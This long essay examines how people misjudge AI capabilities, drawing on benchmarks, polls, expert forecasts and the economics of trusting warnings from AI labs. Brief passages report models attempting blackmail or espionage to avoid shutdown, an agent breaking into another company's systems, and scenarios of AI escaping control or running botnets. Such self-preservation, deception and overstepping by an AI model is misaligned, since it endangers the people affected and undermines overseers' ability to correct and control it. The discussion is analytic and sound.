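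When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants (about 20 people) ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% (about 9 people) when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The sample is small, but the direction of the difference fits the theory that a human-like design encourages people to apply what they know about humans.

Fluent language probably has a similar effect. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be more capable than machine-like ones. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

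The description of a product also influences how people judge it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the model participants used could differ from the one named on the page, so some used a weak model presented with a strong model's name and scores. Participants' evaluations reflected the expectations set by the description more than the model's performance.

A model's own confidence is little help in judging what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them were overconfident, although the Claude models were becoming less so. The models were tested without extended reasoning, which may change their estimates.

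As a result, a more capable model can perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will naturally also give it single-variable calculus, which is easier but which it will get wrong. The first model avoids these errors because its user gives it only arithmetic.

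Their data offer some support for this. Among eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when wrong answers mattered much more. In the second case, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392. That gap is tiny and rests on a statistical model of people's beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is less persuasive than the argument.

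In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that users need to know how reliable a system is on their particular task, but usually see only rough signals of its overall quality. In his economic model, this missing information can keep users from noticing real improvements.

### Ceiling and floor

In November 2026 Google released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that measures this unevenness in current models. It has 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and distinguished a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once in several tries, from its floor, what it does correctly every time.

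| Measure | What the model has to do | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | answer a question correctly once | 96% to 98% |
| Ceiling | succeed at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Floor | get all four variants right on repeated tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could therefore answer these questions but did not always do so. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor score, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Smaller, faster models were among the worst performers, so someone using a cheap model could see many more silly mistakes than someone using the best one.

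The errors must have been concentrated in certain groups of questions. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its errors fell at random, it would get eight answers in a row right only 78% of the time. The best models averaged 85.8%, even though two tries at each of four variants already make eight answers. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that errors about position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

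These scores don't show how often AI gets everyday questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for AI than an ordinary set of simple questions. They also aimed for tasks that most people can do, not tasks that everyone gets right every time.

### Clips of failures

Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary errors. They then wrote their own questions and kept those whose failures would be easy to explain, easy to relate to and shocking. A failure counted as shocking if it looked absurd for a model believed to be so capable. These criteria describe well what makes a clip spread, and they select almost exactly the mistakes that projection leads people to treat as the strongest evidence of low ability.

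ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny error rate would supply plenty of mistakes for such clips. In February 2026, 900 million people used it weekly. If each had asked one simple question a week and it had answered 99.9% of them correctly, it would still have made 900,000 mistakes a week. People who see only the most absurd mistakes can't work out the error rate, because correct answers rarely get posted.

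People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) discusses it in connection with stories of present harms from AI, but it should also apply to clips of AI failures. In April 2026, Axios described the doubters as people who still see AI as "glitchy chatbots and viral fails".

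None of this research measures how much the clips have changed public opinion. The Dewey experiment comes closest, because the parents in it watched someone else's conversation go wrong, much as people do on social media. It found a clear loss of trust, but it covered only a short period and one chatbot. Even an accurate clip usually leaves out which model failed, when it failed, and how often it succeeds.

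### Underestimating growth

Even someone with an accurate picture of AI today may misjudge where it will be in two years. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Trippenbach and colleagues report that experiments have confirmed this bias is widespread, and that it affects even highly educated people who know about it.

Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After four months the system can do a two-hour task. An observer who has seen it gain one hour may expect it to gain another hour every four months, reaching seven-hour tasks two years after the start. Six doublings would bring it to 64 hours, about nine times what the observer expected. The mistake is hard to notice early because the observer's estimate is only one hour too low after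 eight months.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes warnings about recursive self-improvement feel unrealistic, because those warnings describe progress that speeds itself up. This is plausible, but the experiments they rely on concern growth in general, not beliefs about AI. The argument also assumes that growth will continue. Someone who corrects for the bias can make the opposite mistake and extend a curve past the point where it flattens. Lambert raises a similar objection, that lab researchers overlook human bottlenecks.

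Projecting AI's abilities from its mistakes misleads people more when they underestimate how fast AI is improving. A person who saw a chatbot fail a simple test in 2024 may have drawn too strong a conclusion even then. If they also expect slow progress, they have little reason to try again.

### When reliability matters

A sceptic can reply that the people laughing at the clips have understood something important, because visible failures are evidence about reliability, and for most work reliability decides whether a tool is useful. Someone who wants an agent to reconcile their expenses needs it to get this task right, and its score in research mathematics doesn't help them. If they have to check every line, the agent may not save them any time.

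Test results support much of this reply. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a set of 100 chores such as answering long email threads and booking venues. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models, completed 62.5%. Small error rates also add up over a long job, as they do over the many steps of a network attack. Kelly and colleagues accept the practical point themselves, writing that critical tasks need models people can trust to finish without failing.

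So the sceptic is right to refuse to hand over the accounts. But the same model, GPT-6 Astra, broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run it completed. The failed chores don't show that AI can't be dangerous, because some dangers don't require reliability.

Hacking is the clearest case in which occasional success can be enough. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones was 3 in 10. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of including at least one success. An attacker can repeat cheap attempts and tell immediately when one has worked. This advantage shrinks if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

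In parts of AI research, a program can check results automatically, so a lab can let an unreliable system generate a thousand ideas and keep the one that works. Recursive self-improvement may therefore need less reliability than office work, at least where testing an idea is quick and cheap. Where each test requires an expensive training run, a high failure rate would slow it considerably.

Other dangers do depend on reliability. AI will struggle to replace many workers in jobs where mistakes are expensive until it makes fewer mistakes. A system that tried to escape human control through a long, secret operation would also need to be reliable, because one visible slip could lead people to shut it down. Amodei's botnet scenario depends partly on reliability. The agents could fail at most of their break-ins and still build a large network, but they would need to be more reliable to keep control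 of it while people tried to take it back.

Unreliability is dangerous when people trust a system too much. Vafa and colleagues give the example of someone using a model for medical advice it isn't competent to give. In ShellBench, 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. A clip of an absurd mistake is direct evidence of this kind of risk. Greater reliability would reduce the risk, but it would also make a long attack or a secret operation more likely to succeed.

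## What people think AI can do, compared with what it can do

To measure the perception gap, researchers need to know what people believe AI can do and to establish reliably what it can do at that time. They have found people's beliefs much easier to measure. Their results suggest that people underestimate how well AI can do long technical tasks on its own and how fast that ability is growing. People also seem to overestimate how much they can rely on its answers, though there is less evidence for this.

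### A quiz about AI's abilities

The most direct test is a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme risks. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It scored their answers to 16 questions about whether AI already had a certain ability or when it would. Respondents could also answer "never" or "not sure".

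Most respondents knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and even fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. Both abilities matter a great deal in safety warnings.

The firm divided respondents into three groups by score and compared their opinions on two kinds of future AI. Expert-level AI would match human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work.

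| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Superhuman AI should wait until it is safe, or never come | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to build expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

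High scorers were more worried, but they were also keener on some of the benefits. Low scorers gave less support to most arguments on either side, so some of them may have had fewer opinions about AI. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the groups differed more about risks than about benefits. High scorers were 16 to 31 percentage points more likely than low scorers to accept each risk of superhuman AI as a reason against building it, and 0 to 17 points more likely to accept each benefit as a reason for building it.

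The groups also disagreed about who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Low scorers most often chose the technology companies developing it. High scorers preferred international scientific organisations, followed by independent ones.

People who claimed to know AI well often held views closer to those of low scorers on the quiz. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers. Sharing this opinion with low scorers doesn't mean that the other two groups did badly on the quiz. But 80% of high scorers claimed only basic or working knowledge, and high scorers used AI about as often as other adults. Confidence and frequent use don't seem to be good substitutes for testing what someone knows.

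People who worked in AI or machine learning were the most supportive of unrestricted development, at 52%. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, so the 52% is not good evidence of a settled position. The group was also a small part of the sample, which makes its figures less precise.

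### Problems with the answer key

The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the research, had an interest in the result. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) concludes that the public's preference for strong, independent oversight gives policymakers a "clear mandate". A finding that better-informed people want stricter rules strengthens the institute's argument for regulation.

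The questionnaire looks reasonably fair. Respondents read that supporters of advanced AI expect great benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which might have alarmed them. But few respondents accepted that it would follow so quickly, so the statement doesn't seem to have swayed them much.

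The scoring is a bigger problem. Someone who already distrusts AI will tend to answer that it can deceive people and resist being shut down, and the answer key counts both answers as correct. Those two points could lift a respondent from 10 to 12 and into the high-scoring group. The score therefore partly measures worry, which would create some of the link between knowledge and worry. Rescoring people on the other 14 questions would show how much.

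Some of the correct answers are also debatable. The evidence that AI would act to avoid being shut down came largely from simulations. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes research that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which almost every model tested would attempt blackmail or corporate espionage to stay in operation. That is good evidence of what models may try, but a respondent could reasonably have answered "not yet" because no chatbot had stopped anyone from switching it off.

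The correct answers to a quiz about AI capability also change quickly, so someone who memorised those of 2025 could do worse on a newer version. The survey described superhuman AI as a future technology whose abilities would include solving mathematical problems that people had struggled with for centuries. Little more than a year later, an unreleased version of Claude solved one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

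### Does knowledge cause worry?

A survey that questions each person once can't show whether learning about AI makes people more worried. Worried people might read more about AI. Age or schooling could also affect both knowledge and worry, which might explain part of the difference in opinion. Of the high scorers, 53% had a college education and 47% were 55 or older, whereas 78% of low scorers had no college education and 36% were under 35.

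The contrast between knowing about AI and using it also appears elsewhere. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. This makes the pattern more credible but doesn't establish its cause, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. Researchers could test whether knowledge changes opinions by teaching a randomly chosen group what current systems can do and comparing its later opinions with those of an untaught group.

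### Forecasts by experts and the public

Forecasts avoid some of the trouble with answer keys because they can eventually be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions about AI. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

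In the first three rounds, held in 2025, the public's median forecast for 2030 showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The table gives examples from those rounds and from two more in 2026.

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles by the end of 2030 | 12% | 20% |
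| Respondents who expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 6% | 23% |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 35% | 62% |

Most experts and nearly all of the public thought AI would miss the deadline in the mathematics forecast, but AI met it more than four years early. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

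The public was not always further off than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and the public's forecasts were similar. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, but its proof alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

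But experts have underestimated AI on other questions too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only 5 problems out of 15, so the exact score means little. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and especially superforecasters had also underestimated progress on several benchmarks in an earlier tournament. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a specialist at METR found their own January 2026 forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" the following month.

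Expert forecasts are therefore a poor standard for judging public beliefs about technical progress. If experts have been too cautious and the public more cautious still, comparing the two groups makes the public's underestimate look smaller than it is. The most aggressive forecasts may still be wrong. Altman said in January 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Trump's second term. The median LEAP expert later gave 2050, assuming that it arrives this century, though the panel used a demanding definition that required AI to beat most professionals in every non-physical occupation.

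### Agreement about this year, disagreement about the next ten

The public forecast slightly less progress on software tasks than experts did. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when its survey began in April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts. By 8 May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

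The two groups nearly agreed about 2026, but the public expected AI to reach eight hours seven years later than the experts did. The tendency to underestimate exponential growth can explain only some of this gap. The public expected the length to double between April and December, and at that rate it would pass eight hours around the end of 2027. Even if it grew by only another 1.5 hours about every eight months, it would get there in 2029. To arrive at 2037, people must have either expected progress to slow sharply or picked a date that just felt distant. Experts also expected a slowdown, but a much milder one.

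In hindsight, people seem to find that AI has developed faster than they expected. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In an earlier poll by Public First, 42% said recent progress had been faster than expected and only 6% said slower. The accuracy of these answers depends on how well people remember their earlier expectations.

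The public has noticed how fast AI is improving but has not changed its long-term forecasts much. LEAP asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

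### Why other polls find the public expecting fast progress

Other surveys appear to contradict this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. In 2023 the median American expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five, according to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. By these measures, the public expects faster progress than most experts do.

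Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The 2023 survey let people decide what the terms meant, as the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* acknowledges. Someone who thinks of a fluent chatbot as "general intelligence" could reasonably have expected it soon. The 2025 survey defined expert-level AI, but through a long list of abilities, and respondents may have felt AI was already close to having some of them. LEAP asks about a specific task length and success rate, which leaves less open to interpretation and makes reliability part of the question.

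A person can therefore expect "superhuman AI" in five years and still underestimate what an agent can do today. Answers to specific questions are more informative for judging a lab's warning about a particular ability, such as hacking.

LEAP's public sample may not be typical, however. It consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, though the institute weighted their answers to match the US population. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only 16% of adults said the same in February about its effect on society. The difference in wording may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that LEAP's participants think about AI differently from most people.

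### Pessimism is a different thing from disbelief

The best-known comparison of experts and the public measures their attitudes toward AI. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. The public was surveyed in August 2024, but its level of concern had hardly changed by June 2026, when 52% were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026).

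People may expect harm from AI because they think it will be very capable, so expecting harm doesn't show that they think little of its abilities. People who agree about AI's abilities can also disagree about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast it would come.

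The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI overall but considers a specific disaster less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the public put the chance of a major harmful event by 2050 at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. These dangers would seem remote to someone who knows AI mainly as a chatbot, which may partly explain the public's lower figure.

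### The failures people recognise

Li and colleagues studied what people think can go wrong with AI. In August 2025 they gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 scenarios about a fictional AI tool called Waso, most of them based on real incidents. In one, the user asks for recipes without nuts and Waso suggests one that contains them. Some participants read about the failure, while others read only how someone was using Waso and had to say what might go wrong.

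Of the answers from people who had to imagine a failure, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Few mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that people know best the failures they encounter themselves. Improper data collection is harder for users to notice than a false answer because they can't see where the training data came from.

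The design may have exaggerated this pattern, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves committing a crime. The participants were also unusually experienced with AI. Of the 960, 93% used at least one generative AI tool, while only about half of American adults used chatbots even six months later. The scenarios concerned tools that generate text and images, so they can't show whether people would anticipate an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face.

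When participants said who should deal with the possible harms, 48.9% named governments or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. Few named researchers or auditors, even though outsiders depend on them to find failures that users can't see.

### Accuracy and feeling

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't stop people from relying on it too much. When participants in Li and colleagues' study explained their general opinion of AI's capabilities, 54.8% of the answers were entirely positive and only 15.3% mentioned hallucination. One participant wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based." The other participants may have known about hallucination, since unprompted answers leave out much of what people know. But the figures are consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people overestimated ChatGPT on easy mathematics problems.

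Beliefs about whether AI can feel are harder to check because there is no agreed test for feeling. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about subjective experience, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had it at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2034, the medians were 25% and 30%. If the researchers are right, the public overestimates AI here, but only slightly.

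The two groups disagreed more about what AI could do without feeling anything. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book, while most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the abilities in the survey. Someone who believes a judge must have feelings, and that machines have none, will conclude that AI can't do a judge's work, however well it performs on legal tasks. Dreksler and colleagues did not test whether people reason this way, but if they do, reasonable doubts about whether AI has feelings could lead them to underestimate its abilities.

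## How a warning from an interested party should be weighed

A person who doubts that AI can do a judge's work will probably also doubt a lab's warning that AI could kill everyone. They can't test the lab's systems, so they have to decide how much to trust the lab. Psychologists have studied how people make such decisions, and economists have worked out what a listener can reasonably infer from a speaker with something to gain.

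### Honest mistakes and dishonest reports

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate a source's expertise from its bias. Expertise is how closely people think the source's reports follow what later checks find, and bias is how far above or below the truth they think those reports tend to fall. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased but still useful, because its owner can subtract two kilograms. Listeners could correct a lab's warnings in the same way if they knew how much the lab exaggerated, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

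A speaker can be biased without being dishonest. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken about a small town whose main company was endangering a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk polluting the river permanently. Participants read a pro-environment speech by a lawyer running for mayor. The researchers varied whether he had previously sided with industry or environmentalists, and whether his audience was company workers or people who wanted a clean river.

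When the lawyer had an environmentalist background, participants thought he was sincere but believed that his background had distorted his view of the facts. Eagly and colleagues call this a knowledge bias. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, participants suspected a reporting bias, meaning that he knew the truth but had a motive not to state it accurately. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he said something that his background or his audience gave him no reason to say.

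People can suspect a lab of sincere or self-interested bias. A researcher who has spent years among colleagues who expect superintelligence may sincerely overestimate the danger, which is roughly Lambert's complaint about the labs' "religious energy". A company about to sell shares may have reasons to slant what it reports.

Speakers gain credibility by arguing against their own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes an experiment, published by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in 1966, in which a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Self-interest could not explain his position, so listeners had more reason to think he based it on the facts.

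Whether a lab's warning seems to go against its interest depends on what the listener believes about the business. Someone who expects companies to praise their products will be surprised when a lab calls its own product dangerous, and will find the warning more credible for that reason. Someone who thinks danger makes a product look powerful will take the same warning as advertising. These experiments measure what persuades people, so they can't show which listener is right.

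The effect is also unreliable. Wood cites a 1968 study in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. The theory assumes that listeners see the facts as a plausible reason for the speaker's position, and Wood points out that people who strongly disagree may not see them that way. Someone convinced that AI is a toy may look for a hidden motive even when the speaker has plainly given something up.

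Suspicion of a source can wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, but later tended to separate the content from its source and accept it. A warning that people dismiss as marketing may therefore influence them months later, whether or not it is true.

### When talk is cheap

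Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows more and wants a slightly different outcome.

Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants its response to match the danger exactly. The lab wants a response 0.1 higher, perhaps because alarm brings it attention. If the public believed exact figures, a lab that saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The public would come to expect this and subtract 0.1, so the lab would report 0.7, and the public would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

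A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the lab says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds with the average of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the lab wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

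If the lab wanted a response only 0.01 too high, it could convey as many as seven categories, but its words would carry no information if it wanted a response 0.25 or more too high. These figures are invented, but Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, says that talk is also worthless when the speaker wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is, but that interests overlap more often than one might think. A lab's staff, like everyone else, would die in a catastrophe, so they share the public's interest in a proper response to an extreme danger, even if they also want investment and favourable rules. The theory gives a listener some reason to take seriously a warning that the risk is "high", and much less reason to trust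 an exact percentage.

Some statements are riskier to fake than others. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, contrasts the degree on a doctor's wall with a phone message from an old friend. A doctor who forges a degree faces heavy penalties, whereas someone who leaves a misleading message faces almost none. A lab's post on X is like the phone message. Its risk disclosures to investors are closer to the degree, because misleading investors can be expensive. But a company is in more danger if it omits a risk than if it includes one, so listing extinction among many risks would be fairly weak evidence that its directors expect it.

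### What a costly act can show

People often ask labs to prove their sincerity with a sacrifice. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when this would work. In his example, an employer can't tell workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second 0.5.

If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they don't get the education, while a more productive worker would spend only 0.75, so they do. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

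To be a costly signal, an act must be more expensive for someone whose message is false, not just expensive. If a three-month halt in training costs a lab $1 billion, a lab that expects the training to end in disaster would see some benefit in halting, while an unworried lab would only lose the money. The halt would then be a costly signal. But if it also brought the lab $1 billion worth of good publicity, or if the lab had planned to stop anyway, an unworried lab could afford it too. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the training had stopped.

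Even a perfect costly signal only addresses reporting bias, where people say things they don't believe. Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested makes it hard to believe that he was pretending, but someone with a distorted view of the danger would have given up the shares too.

Reputation can partly replace costly signals as a reason to believe a warning. Spence assumes that job seekers appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, which is why they need costly signals. Labs issue warnings year after year and have a reputation to lose. This gives them a reason to be accurate about claims that others can check soon, such as what a model can do in a test, but much less reason to be careful about the chance of extinction within ten years.

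### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a listener should hold after hearing a warning:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ [P(warning | danger) × P(danger) + P(warning | no danger) × P(no danger)]

P(danger) is how likely the listener thinks the danger is before hearing the warning. P(warning | danger) is the chance that the lab would warn if the danger were real, and P(warning | no danger) is the chance that it would warn if there were no danger. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

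Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that the lab would warn with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the lab would warn in 90 of them. It would also warn in 90 of the other 900. Half of the warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%.

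Now suppose the listener thinks that warnings help the lab's sales, and that the lab would issue one 60% of the time even when there is no danger. It would then warn in 540 of the 900 harmless situations. Only 90 of its 630 warnings would be correct, so the listener should put the probability of danger at about 14%.

| Starting belief | After a warning, if the lab would warn without danger 10% of the time | After a warning, if it would do so 60% of the time | After the second kind of warning and a supporting independent check |
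|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 63% |
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% | 13% |

The second row is for someone who starts at 1%, perhaps because the AI they have used seems too weak to do much damage. The combined effect of this lower starting belief and suspicion is easier to see in odds. A trusting listener who starts at 10% ends with odds of 1 to 1 that the danger is real. Suspicion alone would reduce these odds to 1 to 6, and the lower starting belief alone would reduce them to 1 to 11. Together they reduce the odds to 1 to 66, because the two effects multiply. The lower starting belief may also increase suspicion, since a person who thinks the product is poor needs some explanation for the warning, and marketing is an obvious one.

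Even the suspicious listener should become slightly more worried, because the lab is still more likely to warn if the danger is real. "They would say that anyway" is at best a reason to ignore a warning. The warning would be reassuring only if labs were less likely to warn when the danger was real, for instance because a lab that had found something alarming would hide it from regulators. If the lab warned with probability 0.5 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it was not, the listener's estimate of the danger should fall from 10% to about 8.5%.

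The last column adds an independent check, with a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. This raises the suspicious listener's estimate that the danger is real from about 14% to about 63%. Such a check can correct both kinds of bias, as long as the evaluators have their own access to the evidence and don't depend on the lab's goodwill.

They must also be free to contradict the lab. Suppose they would report a danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.09 if it were not. A report that they had found nothing should then lower the listener's probability of the danger from 14% to about 2%. If the lab can choose what they see or suppress what they find, a supporting report should raise the odds of the danger by much less than a factor of ten. Further warnings from the same lab should usually raise them even less, since its employees see the same internal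 results and have many of the same incentives.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A listener can use a lab's past warnings to estimate how often it warns without cause. Each false alarm is a reason to raise that estimate from something like 0.1 towards 0.6. Most of the evidence on whether people do raise it comes from research on weather, especially tornadoes. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

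*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. It found that a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The study controlled for other influences but did not observe whether people took shelter.

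Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but they didn't seem to know that their counties had more of them. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. False alarms that people don't notice seem unlikely to discourage them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

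*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study that surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, found no such effect. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, nearly all the counties had very high false alarm ratios, averaging about 87%, so the study provides little evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

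Only an experiment can rule out differences between places. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports one in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. Participants trusted and followed the advice less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate. According to Lim and colleagues, lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

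The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that a high false alarm ratio makes warnings less effective over time. The studies are more divided. Some loss of compliance is likely, but people still respond to a system that is wrong most of the time.

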